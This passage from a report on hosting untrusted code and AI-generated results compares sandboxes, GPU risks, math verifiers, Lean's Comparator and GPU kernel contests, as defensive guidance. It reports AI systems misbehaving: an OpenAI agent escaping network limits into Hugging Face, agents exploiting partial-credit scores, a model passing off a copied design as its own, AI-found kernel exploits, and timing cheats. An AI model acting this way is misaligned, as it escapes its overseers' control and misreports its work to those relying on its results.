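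The second measurement counts kernel features that past attacks have exploited, but the same count can mean very different risks in a microVM and a container. Most of the features that a script can reach in a microVM belong to the guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits one is still inside the virtual machine, whereas in daytona, the container, they belong to the host. Arrakis, a microVM, can therefore do worse than daytona on this measurement without contradicting the first. One of arrakis's twelve features does deserve attention, because the default settings let the script use the processor's virtualisation support to start further virtual machines, which exposes more of the host's code than the other microVMs do.

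Daytona did poorly partly because it started every container in Docker's "privileged" mode, which turns off the filter on system calls and several other protections. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven extra layers of protection, and an operator could add five of them only by changing Daytona's source code. A well-configured container would do better. Daytona has changed since then. Prasakis lists it as offering microVMs as well as containers, and notes that its code moved to private repositories in June 2026.

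A better configuration would not stop most of the leaks, because a container shares the host's kernel and can read much of the information about the machine that the kernel exposes. Daytona revealed the host's kernel version, which an attacker can use to work out which known flaws remain open, and the serial numbers of its disks. A submission that can identify the host's test machine can behave well there and differently elsewhere.

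In the 24 months to 20 May 2026, the five engines had 11 published flaws between them, while the Linux kernel had about 3,500. Most of these kernel flaws would be no use for an escape, but a script in a container can try any that its system calls can trigger. This is the strongest argument for a separate kernel. Even so, Firecracker, which restricts its own process to 55 system calls, had two flaws that crossed the boundary to the host. One could corrupt the monitor's memory and the other could overwrite files on the host, although no one had published a complete takeover using either. Restricting system calls limits how much code an attacker can reach, but that code can still have bugs.

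No one had published a flaw in libkrun, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour, because they found no sign that anyone had looked hard for one. Projects usually look for such flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones crash it. Of the five engines, only gVisor had a public fuzzer running continuously. Firecracker had none in its public code, though Amazon may well run one internally. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks only compiled them and never ran them. One of them covered the virtual disk code, where an outside security researcher later found a flaw by hand that could let a guest take over the host.

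The last column of the table may matter most to someone choosing a product. The engines' developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's released theirs 165 to 458 days before the announcement. But arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The self-hosted version of e2b had lacked a fix for one of Firecracker's escape flaws for at least 44 days. Daytona, which has the weakest barrier, had every fix. A host that picks a microVM for its strong design but never updates it may be running one with a published flaw.

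Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not rank the products overall, but gVisor was the only one that fully met their standard for resisting escapes. They did not test whether code in one sandbox can spy on another on the same machine. A contest that runs several strangers' submissions side by side would need that evidence, or it could give each submission its own machine.

### What a GPU changes

The study's scripts used only the main processor. A training script normally needs a GPU and its driver. Part of the driver is a library that runs inside the sandbox with the script. The rest runs in the host's kernel, with the kernel's privileges, and the script sends it commands through a general-purpose system call named `ioctl`. The driver is large and receives commands directly from untrusted code.

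gVisor does not re-implement NVIDIA's driver, so here it makes an exception to the rule that the Sentry answers every call. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the Sentry copies each permitted command and passes it to the host's driver with very little intervention. It blocks commands that are not on its list, and it still protects against flaws in the rest of Linux. If a permitted command triggers a flaw in the driver, though, gVisor offers no protection. It also doesn't check the areas of memory that the GPU reads and writes directly.

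The effect on the overall risk can be large. Let $a$ be the probability that an attacker has a usable flaw in the Sentry, $b$ the same for the host's kernel and $g$ for the GPU driver, and assume that these are independent. Without a GPU, the attacker needs the first two together, with probability $ab$. With a GPU, a driver flaw alone is enough, and the probability of an escape becomes

$$1-(1-ab)(1-g).$$

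If all three probabilities were 1%, the GPU would raise the risk from 0.01% to about 1%, a hundredfold. These figures are invented, and gVisor's list of permitted commands makes $g$ smaller than it would be in a container. But the example shows why gVisor's developers urge users to keep the driver up to date. Updating takes some care, because each version of gVisor works only with certain driver versions.

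A virtual machine can avoid sharing the driver if the host gives it a whole GPU. The driver then runs in the guest kernel, so a flaw in it gives an attacker control of only the guest. The host still depends on the hardware to stop the GPU from accessing other programs' memory, and it has to clear the GPU before the next submission. Google Cloud advises against letting sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them. A host that reruns timed training scripts loses little by not sharing GPUs, since sharing would distort the timing anyway.

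The software that connects a GPU to a container can have flaws too. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit needs administrator rights on the host to make the GPU driver available inside a container before the container's own program starts. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a flaw in these set-up steps. Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry, *PT-2025-29902*, classes it as an "untrusted search path", meaning that a program looks for its components in a place an attacker can influence. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could use the flaw to gain full administrator access to the host. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. In MITRE's record of the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation as of 18 July 2025.

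A stronger sandbox would not necessarily have helped, because the toolkit does this work before the sandbox takes effect, and gVisor, according to the project, does not protect against attacks on software that runs earlier. The choice of what to accept from contributors matters more. A contributor can influence the set-up if the host accepts complete container images (packaged file systems with their own settings), but has much less influence if the host builds the image itself and adds only the contributor's script.

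### One configuration, piece by piece

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. The system runs code written by its agents, but a project that accepts outside submissions could start from the same sandbox settings.

Each experiment runs in its own Docker container, which Docker deletes afterwards. This removes whatever the script left in the container, but not what it wrote to any shared folder. The script runs under the user ID of whoever started the system, not as the administrator. This makes an escape harder and limits its damage, but an escaped script may have access to all of that user's files. Anyone running strangers' code should therefore run it under a separate account that owns nothing.

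The container may use 8 GB of memory, and the system stops it after a set time, by default between five and ten minutes. These limits keep a runaway or hostile script from using up the resources other programs on the machine need. Liu and colleagues mention no limit on disk space or on the number of processes. Without a process limit, a script that keeps starting copies of itself can make a machine unusable even if each copy needs little memory. The script can read common datasets from a folder but can't change them.

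The network is on while the system installs software and downloads data, and off during the experiment. This stops the experiment from sending anything out or downloading a finished answer. Installing a package can run code, so contributors who can choose the packages can run their own code while the network is on. The container should therefore hold nothing secret at that stage. The host can add private data after it cuts the connection.

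AutoResearchClaw cuts the network connection with firewall rules set inside the container. If the experiment kept the special privileges needed to change those rules, it could remove them. It is safer for the host to install everything in one container, copy the files to another that never had a network connection, and run the experiment there.

Some hosts can't turn the network off completely, so they allow connections only to approved sites, which is much weaker protection than it looks. Docker warns that allowing a broad address such as github.com allows everything on that site, including pages where anyone can post, so a script could send stolen data there. The software that enforces network limits can also have flaws. Prasakis mentions an OpenAI agent that got past such limits through a chain of flaws and broke into Hugging Face. On a rented cloud machine, the host should also block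 the internal address from which programs can request information about the machine and its project.

### Why a list of forbidden functions is not a barrier

Before AutoResearchClaw runs a script, it scans the code and rejects functions that run other programs, delete folders or execute text as code, and modules that open network connections or call code written in other languages. It also compares the imported modules with an approved list.

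The check examines names, but what a program does depends on which code finally runs. In Python, a function is a value, so a program can store it under a new name, pick it out of a collection, or reach it through another library that uses it legitimately. AutoResearchClaw's container includes more than 80 scientific packages, including PyTorch, and many of them open files, start processes or run compiled code. Whoever writes the list has to think of every route through these packages, because an attacker needs only one that is missing.

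No program can decide, for every possible script, whether the script will ever call a particular function. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop. Any check, however clever, must therefore miss some harmful scripts or reject some harmless ones. A crude check that bans the word `eval`, for example, would reject `model.eval()`, the PyTorch command that prepares a model for testing.

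Turning off the network does not have this weakness. If the container has no connection, it makes no difference whether the script tries to use one through a forbidden module, a renamed function or a flaw in PyTorch. The list is still useful for catching mistakes early, such as an agent's script that would delete a folder, and for warning the host early that something is wrong.

AutoResearchClaw gives the script its scoring functions in a read-only module, but the script can still replace the functions after loading them, as in autoresearch. Making the module read-only therefore doesn't justify Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the script cannot redefine how the system measures it.

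### Testing that the sandbox is there

A sandbox can also be missing without anyone noticing. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) studied how different instructions affect AI coding agents, using separate programs to check their work. One of these checkers used Verus, a verification tool for Rust. A comment in the checker's file said that it ran in a sandbox, but Hickey searched the file and found no other trace of one. The checker had been processing the agents' code without any isolation.

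Hickey's remedy is to test the barrier before every run. Five probes attempt actions such as reaching the network, reading protected files and writing through a linked folder. The launch program starts the experiment only if every probe's latest result is a pass for the exact version of the script it is about to use. SaltBench also searches the text of the agents' commands for suspicious ones, but Hickey keeps this as a record of attempts and does not rely on it to block them.

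The probes later turned out to miss one way of reading protected files. The sandbox covered the commands that an agent typed into a command line, and the probes tried to read protected files the same way, so the sandbox blocked these attempts and the probes passed. But the agent also had a built-in tool for reading files, which ran outside the sandbox. Hickey checked the logs of 278 runs of one experiment and found that no agent had used this tool on a protected file, though no barrier would have stopped it. Hickey reports that this layer of the sandbox remains unmeasured for 124 later runs, because the probe that tests it did not exist yet and cannot be applied to finished runs.

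A host has to probe every route a submission can use, including any tools the host provides. For AutoResearchClaw's settings, suitable probes would try to contact a server the host controls, use 9 GB of memory, run past the time limit and change a file in the dataset folder. All of these should fail. The host should also run the probes once without the sandbox to check that they succeed. Otherwise, the host could mistake a failure caused by a typo for a working barrier.

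### What is left inside

Running a script in a sandbox doesn't verify its results, because the script can still print a false loss. A sandbox also doesn't protect anything the host puts inside it. According to gVisor, an attacker who controls the program can access everything the sandbox is allowed to use. In Docker's microVM sandboxes, according to University of Cambridge guidance, code can't reach the host's other files, processes or passwords, but it can reach the project folder and anything the user brings in. A submission could therefore read an access token supplied for downloading data, so the host should download the data itself and put only the data in the sandbox. If the script must use a database or another outside service, that service needs its own protection, because the sandbox doesn't cover it.

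Information can leak even when a sandbox controls every system call. Programs on the same processor share parts of its hardware, and one program can sometimes infer another's data from small timing differences. gVisor does not prevent this, and virtual machines do not prevent it reliably. The simplest defence is to keep secrets off the machine.

The programmer Julia Evans, quoted in Willison (2023), described an approach to running strangers' code that was "20% sandboxing" and 80% making the machine not worth attacking. Programs could run for only one second, without network access, on a machine with a very small processor and no sensitive data.

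A host that reruns training scripts can't copy all of this. It has to let them run for minutes or hours, and attackers may want to use a fast GPU for their own work, such as mining cryptocurrency. But the host can limit an escape from the sandbox to temporary use of an empty machine by renting the GPU through a separate account with a spending limit, giving the machine no passwords or access to the project's other computers, and erasing it after each submission.

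Participants in autoresearch@home run other people's scripts on their own computers, which may hold personal files, saved passwords and the keys to their other projects. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who use AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Renting an empty machine may protect participants better than running the scripts in even the best sandbox on their home computer.

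## Mathematical results: answers sent as data and proofs sent as code

Some hosts don't need to run a contributor's program. If a contributor claims to have found a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of spheres, they can send it as a list of numbers, and the host can test it with its own program. If they claim to have proved a theorem, they can write the proof in a language that a computer can check, although compiling the proof means running the contributor's code. In both cases the check can be almost complete, and it normally gives the same answer every time, so the host doesn't have to separate real improvements from luck.

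### Answers that contain no code

EinsteinArena, which opened on 19 March 2026, is a website where anyone's AI agents can work on open mathematical problems. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. Each problem has a description in words, an exact format for answers and a verifier, which is a Python program that gives each answer a single score. Agents send their answers as JSON, a plain-text notation for numbers, lists and labelled values. The server runs the verifier on each answer inside a sandbox from E2B, whose self-hosted version was one of the five products compared above.

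A list of coordinates can't open a file or contact another computer. To attack the host, a contributor would need to exploit a flaw in the verifier or in the program that reads the JSON, and would then still be inside the sandbox. The verifier must still handle malformed answers. A coordinate might be infinite or "not a number", a special value for which a test such as "less than 2" is always false, so a careless check for overlapping spheres would find none. Bianchi and colleagues took many of their verifiers from earlier research and added checks for invalid answers, but frequently had to strengthen the verifiers again after agents exposed new weaknesses.

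Anyone can download the verifiers, which contain no held-out data. A verifier checks answers against the mathematical problem itself, so an answer that passes a correct verifier is a solution, however the agent found it. Publishing the verifiers saves the host work, because agents can test their attempts on their own machines and submit only those that improve on the record.

Not every verifier on the site checks everything. The one for a problem related to the prime number theorem draws ten million samples. If an answer breaks the rules at a share $f$ of the possible points, a test on $N$ random points misses this with probability

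$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}.$$

With ten million points, the test would have a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one point in ten million, and a 90% chance of missing a fault ten times rarer. A host that relies on sampling should also draw new points for each submission, or agents could fit their answers to the old ones.

To register, an agent has to do some computation, a method called proof of work. The server sends a random 32-byte challenge and a difficulty $k$. The agent must find a number $n$ such that applying SHA-256, a standard function whose output looks random, to the challenge followed by $n$ gives a result that starts with $k$ zero bits. No known method is much better than guessing. Each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$, so the agent needs about $2^k$ guesses on average, or about a million at $k=20$, while the server can check the answer by computing SHA-256 once.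 Registering 400 accounts means doing this 400 times, which discourages mass registration but won't stop someone with plenty of computers. Fake identities are also less useful here because EinsteinArena decides nothing by vote. The work is required for each account and not for each submission, so a host worried about floods of submissions also needs to limit how many each account can make.

The best answers are public too, and agents are supposed to build on them. Without a further rule, an agent could download the leading answer, improve its last digit and take first place. EinsteinArena therefore requires a new leader to beat the old one by a minimum amount, which the organisers set for each problem. The minimum has to be large enough to exclude trivial changes and differences in rounding between computers, but real progress can also be tiny. The record for packing 21 circles into a rectangle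 rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255, and a minimum of one millionth would have excluded that improvement.

By May 2026, agents had set new records on 11 of the site's 15 problems. Another AI system, SimpleTES, has since beaten one of those records.

### Why sixteen digits were not enough

The largest of these advances concerned the kissing number, the greatest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, six coins fit around a seventh. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for roughly 40 years, then 592, then 593. Agents on EinsteinArena found one with 594, and Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend it to 604.

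If every sphere has radius 1, the centres $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of the outer spheres lie at distance 2 from the origin, and any two of them must be at least 2 apart. An arrangement either satisfies this or doesn't, which gives an agent no sign that it is getting closer. The verifier therefore adds up the overlaps:

$$C=\sum_{i<j}\max\bigl(0,\;2-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\bigr).$$

The arrangement is valid exactly when $C=0$. Agents working on 594 spheres were stuck at a score near 0.156 for a long time before one found a different arrangement that scored 0.0119. Others refined it, and an agent called KawaiiCorgi replaced the score with a smoother function and reduced the remaining error from about $10^{-10}$ to about $10^{-50}$.

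Most programs store numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Just below 2, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about $2.2\times10^{-16}$ apart. If two sphere centres are $2-10^{-50}$ apart, the program rounds the distance to 2, and the verifier can give a perfect score to an invalid arrangement. Rounding can also push a true distance of 2 slightly below 2, so that the verifier rejects a valid arrangement. The host could avoid those rejections by tolerating tiny overlaps, but then it would knowingly accept arrangements that don't fit. Even an overlap of $10^{-50}$ matters, because the mathematical question is whether the spheres fit exactly, and there may be no way to turn a near miss into a fit.

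The organisers rewrote the verifier after launch to compute with 80 digits, which is easily enough to tell an overlap of $10^{-50}$ from zero. But an overlap of $10^{-90}$ would still disappear, and by then agents had shown that they could shrink the error by 40 orders of magnitude. Whole numbers solve the problem completely. KawaiiCorgi noticed that most of the inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$ were very close to simple integers such as −2, 0 or 1, and adjusted the arrangement to make them exact. Suppose that, after rescaling, every centre has whole-number coordinates and the same squared length $m$. Then

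$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 = 2m-2\,x_i\cdot x_j,$$

and the spheres don't overlap exactly when $x_i\cdot x_j\le m/2$. Computing this takes only additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so there is nothing to round. For 604 spheres there are 182,106 pairs, which a laptop can check almost at once. EinsteinArena uses exact arithmetic when an answer consists of integers.

### Attacking the verifier before using it

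EinsteinArena's organisers found the precision problem after launch. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that tries to find such problems before the search begins. In its autonomous mode, one AI agent chooses an open problem and writes a verifier for it. A program that the agents can't change then runs the verifier on at least four cases with known outcomes. A second agent audits the task and tries to construct invalid answers that the verifier accepts. The same program replays each attempt. After the search, another agent receives the problem and the best answer, but not the verifier, and writes its own checker.

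The problem chosen in the first run came from EinsteinArena. The goal is to find the largest set of 16-bit words in which no two words can become identical after each loses two bits. A receiver can recover a word from such a set even if two of its bits are lost. The auditing agent prepared 18 files of attempted cheats, and the verifier rejected them all. But the agent also found that the task's stated record was out of date. The first agent had taken the record of 215 words from a 2026 paper, while EinsteinArena's leaderboard already listed sets of 216 to 223. The auditing agent downloaded the set of 223, confirmed that it was valid and sent the task back for correction.

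Without this audit, the system could have rediscovered a public answer and announced it as a new record. The claim would have been false even though the verifier worked correctly, because the verifier tests a set of words and can't check whether the literature already has an answer as good. Against the corrected record, the search ended in a tie at 223. The whole run cost $9.86, including $1.90 for the two rounds of auditing.

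Eighteen failed cheats show that one agent couldn't break the verifier, which is useful but limited evidence. In the second run, the auditor's 23 attempts also failed, but the scoring gave worse answers higher scores. The task was to find a smaller sorting network for 31 inputs, meaning a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The agent that wrote the task had reversed the ends of the scoring range, so the record of 180 steps scored 0.455 and a network with 179 would have scored 0.364. Since the system reports the highest-scoring answer, it would have ignored a new record. The search didn't find one, so the mistake did no damage. Ganesan's remedy is to include known answers of different quality among the test cases and check that the better ones score higher.

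The sorting network also shows the difference between sampling and a complete check. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts any other values, so the verifier tried all $2^{31}$ such sequences, about two billion, in roughly 15 seconds. The closest attempt with 179 steps failed on exactly one. A test on ten million random sequences would have missed that failure 99.5% of the time.

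Scores that reward partial progress need care. On a problem about quantum error-correcting codes, Ganesan's formula gave an unconfirmed code of size 25 a higher score than a confirmed one of size 24, and agents exploited this. The corrected formula gives credit only to candidates that come much closer to satisfying the conditions. The kissing-number score has the same weakness in principle, since a candidate that scores 0.0119 is good progress but is not a valid arrangement of 594 spheres. A host can use such a score to guide the search, but should announce a record only when the exact test passes.

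### Proofs that run while they compile

Most open problems require a proof that something holds in every case, or that no object of some kind exists, rather than an object that a short program can test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore presents a benchmark in which each answer is a formal proof. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

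Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, it resolved three more, including a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

A fully detailed proof would be far too long for most people to write by hand. People writing proofs in Lean instead use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "try all the cases". Each tactic is a program that works out the detailed steps. Lean then passes the result to its kernel, a comparatively small program (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) that checks every step against the rules of logic. If a tactic has a bug and produces a wrong step, the kernel should reject the proof, which is why Lean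 can let anyone write new tactics.

Tactics run while Lean compiles a proof file, and the file can also contain commands that run ordinary code during compilation. A host that compiles a stranger's proof is therefore running code the stranger wrote. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that if a malicious library compromises the machine this way, "no further meaningful checks are possible". It recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

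Lean's editor shows blue double check marks next to a theorem once Lean has accepted its proof. The marks are reliable enough for someone working on their own proof, but they offer little protection against cheating. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the marks appear beside a few lines of nonsense. The trick relied on a flaw outside Lean's kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text, and worked in all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

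### How Comparator checks a proof

FrontierMath Erdős accepts a proof only if it passes Lean's Comparator, a tool designed to check proofs from contributors who may be trying to cheat. The benchmark uses two containers without network access. The agent works in one and can change anything there, including its copy of Lean. Only the text of the agent's proof moves to the other container, which holds Comparator and a clean copy of Lean.

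The check begins with a file in which the host has stated the conjecture and put Lean's placeholder, `sorry`, in place of a proof. The host must not have compiled any of the contributor's files on that machine beforehand, because hostile code could have altered the conjecture.

Comparator then compiles the contributor's file in a sandbox that lets it write almost nowhere except the project's build folder. A separate tool, also in the sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data. Comparator makes all its decisions outside the sandbox, using the exported data, so the contributor's code cannot run again. From here on, much like EinsteinArena, the host uses its own program to check a complicated piece of data.

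The sandbox lets the submission read every file its account can read, so it matters that FrontierMath Erdős cuts the network connection. Lean's instructions also include an extra setting to guard against a known weakness in the sandboxing tool. Hosts need this setting until they run Linux 7.1.

Next, Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the host's statement and that every definition the statement depends on matches the host's. Without the second check, a contributor could redefine "prime" so that a conjecture about prime numbers becomes trivial, and the theorem would still look right to a reader.

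Comparator also lists the axioms that the proof uses. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a contributor could declare the conjecture itself as an axiom. Leaving `sorry` in the proof also adds an axiom. FrontierMath Erdős permits only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. This also excludes proofs that run compiled code and trust its output, because Lean records an extra axiom for them. Such proofs can be convenient for long calculations, but to accept them the host would have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

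Finally, Comparator runs the entire exported proof through the kernel again, regardless of what Lean accepted during compilation. A contributor therefore gains nothing by using the Lean setting that turns off the kernel's check, or by running code during compilation that adds theorems without submitting them to the kernel.

The host still has to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox (with Linux and the hardware under it) and its own statement of the problem, including the library definitions that statement uses. It doesn't have to trust the AI system, its tactics or the machine it worked on. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) relied on this at Google DeepMind in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*. Their agents could change any file in their workspace, and so could have weakened a theorem or added an axiom. But Comparator tested every submission against a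 fixed specification, so the researchers had to review only the specification. Lean's public leaderboard, LeanEval, accepts proofs from outsiders on the same basis.

People can also check proofs by reading them, but this takes far more effort. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a rival project, First Proof, in which AI systems write proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. They could judge novelty and clarity, which Lean can't, but referees have to repeat this work for every new system. However, formal checking rejects correct ideas that a contributor can't express in Lean. For example, an argument may rely on a standard result that nobody has added to Lean's mathematical library, and proving that result could take longer than proving the argument itself.

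### A submission that reported its own axioms

A host that builds its own proof checker can easily get one of these steps wrong. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) used language models to design spacecraft controllers. The model proposes numerical settings, and a program writes Lean proofs that the best designs behave as required, such as docking within a certain number of steps. An audit then checks for forbidden axioms.

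The original audit read the list of axioms from the build log, the text that appears while Lean compiles a file. But code in the file can also print to the log, including a made-up list of axioms. The audit accepted a proof of `False`, a statement that by definition has no valid proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, so anyone who could get such a proof past the audit could "prove" that a controller was safe or unsafe. AI agents that the researchers had set to attack the system found the flaw.

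The host trusted the log here, which is the same mistake as trusting the validation loss printed by a training script. Instead of reading the log, a separate program now queries Lean directly for the axioms each theorem depends on, and rejects the file if it finds any beyond the standard three. The researchers also added a permanent test that inserts a false axiom and fails unless the audit rejects it. All 102 Lean files they cite passed the new audit.

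Querying Lean directly prevents forged reports, but it doesn't recheck the proofs. Compile-time code could add a theorem without the kernel's approval, and that theorem might not depend on any forbidden axiom. The risk was small for Jain and colleagues because their own program wrote the proofs for the reported designs. A host that accepts proof files from strangers also needs the final step of Comparator's check.

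Jain and colleagues had another problem that no proof checker could have caught. In a pilot run, a model that could read the project's files found an earlier design and returned it as its own, with all 24 numbers matching. Copying didn't make the design any worse, but the claim that the model had produced it was false. After the researchers hid the files, a run with the same random seed reached a guaranteed docking time of 24,629 steps, compared with 9,484 for the copied design. EinsteinArena avoids this problem by allowing copying, but a host that compares AI systems or pays for discoveries has to control what contributors can read.

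### When the kernel is wrong

Comparator's verdict is only as reliable as Lean's kernel, which proved faulty in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean detected no gaps in the disproof, but it was worthless because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

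skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it built a simplified version of the definition and checked that. Some parts of the original were missing from the simplified version, so nothing checked them, and a contributor could hide an error there. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug worked even through Comparator. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report on 28 July.

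One defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argued that Lean needed such external checkers again, and presented one written in Lean itself. Another, nanoda, is written in Rust. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the official design. Nanoda did check the part of the Collatz file that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version of nanoda accepted the file anyway because of an unrelated bug. In exactly that part, the file had an expression that the old version wrongly allowed. This bug had been public for about a week, and Kumar couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

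More bugs followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists several that Lean's developers fixed on 21 August. With the Collatz bug, they show how much a second kernel helps:

| Flaw in the official kernel | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Skipped part of a nested data type (the Collatz bug) | Did not have this bug, but an old version accepted the file through another one |
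| Misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | Also accepted the false proof |
| Gave different answers about equality depending on earlier questions | Rejected both known exploits |
| Corrupted its memory when a counter overflowed | Not affected |

If a contributor needs a separate flaw in each of two kernels, the probabilities multiply, as they do for gVisor's two layers. With a 5% chance of a usable flaw in each kernel, the chance of having both is 0.25%. But one of the four flaws in the table was present in both kernels. If a quarter of all flaws were shared, the chance would be at least 1.25%, five times as high. Four cases are too few to estimate the real share, but they show that two programs implementing the same rules can contain the same error.

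A kernel can also fail by accepting part of a submission without checking it. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, part of a public collection of test cases for kernels, defines the natural numbers with a wrong calculation rule. A correct kernel works out the rules itself and compares them with those in the file. If a bug makes it compare the file's rules with themselves, they will always match. The Nanoda kernel accepted the test's false proof until its developers fixed the bug.

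AI systems found several of these bugs. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The bug could be exploited only by code running in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect Comparator. OpenAI's internal models produced exploits for two of the August bugs. AI agents invited to prove hard theorems may therefore also be able to break the host's checker, which could be easier than proving some of the theorems.

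Lean now comes with five kernels, including two that their developers have verified as correct, and Comparator has a "paranoid" mode that requires several of them to agree. The host has to keep all of them up to date. The Collatz file was accepted because of a bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. The host should also keep every proof it has accepted and recheck them all after each kernel fix, which is straightforward because the proofs don't change.

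For important results, people can look for the mathematical idea behind a proof, since a proof that worked only because of a kernel bug would not have one. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved, and on a first look found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of one of them.

### When the statement is wrong

A perfect kernel would still establish only the formal statement. Lean can't tell whether that statement is what people meant, and small differences can make a hard problem trivial. One of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős says that for every whole number $n>2$ there are whole numbers $1\le x<y<z$ with

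$$\frac4n=\frac1x+\frac1y+\frac1z.$$

Suppose someone writes this in Lean using natural-number division, which drops the remainder. For $n>4$, the left side is then 0, and $x=2$, $y=3$, $z=4$ make the right side 0. For $n=3$ and $n=4$, both sides equal 1 if $x=1$, $y=2$, $z=3$. Comparator would accept this as a complete and valid proof, although the statement it proves is of no mathematical interest.

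The form of the question can also leave a loophole. Lean's documentation for Comparator describes a challenge in which the contributor must fill in an answer and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The host wants "true" or "false", but a contributor can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore advises hosts to have a person or another program inspect any answer contributors fill in. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this loophole by asking for a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, both of which the host has written out in advance.

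Adamczewski and Bloom give an example of how much the wording can matter. An earlier project ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and the agent resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. In one of the others, the word "density" could have several meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. The agent's proofs can therefore all be correct without settling what Erdős wanted to know.

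Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their benchmark's 68 statements from a public library of formal conjectures and produced the other 18 with an automatic pipeline. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, checked each of those 18 against the original problem and chose one reading where the problem was ambiguous. Someone still has to review the statements, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and the host can review it once, before any submission arrives.

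The gap is wider when a theorem is about the physical world. The proofs by Jain and colleagues contain numbers that combine the spacecraft's motion, the time step and the controller's settings, so a mistake in combining them could produce a valid proof about the wrong spacecraft. The researchers guard against this by stating the intended model separately and proving that the numbers match it. But the model is a simplification. Some of the proofs guarantee how close a pursuing spacecraft will get to one that is trying to escape. The researchers recalculated this distance with a different approximation of how the escaping craft's thrust acts during each step. For the six designs with the smallest guaranteed distances, it grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7, and the leading designs no longer ranked first. The original proofs are still valid for the original model.

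## GPU kernel contests and agent benchmarks: submissions that manipulate their own score

The host can measure a submission's speed only while the submission is running, and the submission can interfere with the measurement. This is a constant problem in contests for fast kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor.

GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, holds GPU kernel contests on an open platform called KernelBot. The paper *KernelBot* reports that the platform received over 25,000 submissions in its first two contests, and that GPU MODE publishes every entry once a contest ends. The platform's designers wanted the winning kernels to be usable directly in popular AI models, so a false result can do damage beyond the leaderboard. Researchers also use the leaderboards as a benchmark. *Learning to Discover at Test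 Time* (2026), for example, reports an AI-written kernel 50% faster than the best human entry on one type of GPU.

### How a contest checks and times a kernel

A contestant submits a Python file with a function that starts the kernel. The host's evaluation program generates test inputs, calls the function and compares the output with a correct result, usually from a slower reference program. Rounding makes small differences unavoidable, so the evaluation program accepts any output within a set tolerance.

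Calling a GPU function only puts the kernel in a queue. Python moves on without waiting for it to run, so an ordinary clock could stop before the GPU had done anything. The evaluation program therefore puts one marker in the queue before the kernel and another after it, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. If a submission does its work in a second queue, the measured time can leave that work out. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a Stanford benchmark for AI-written kernels, lists this among the common cheats.

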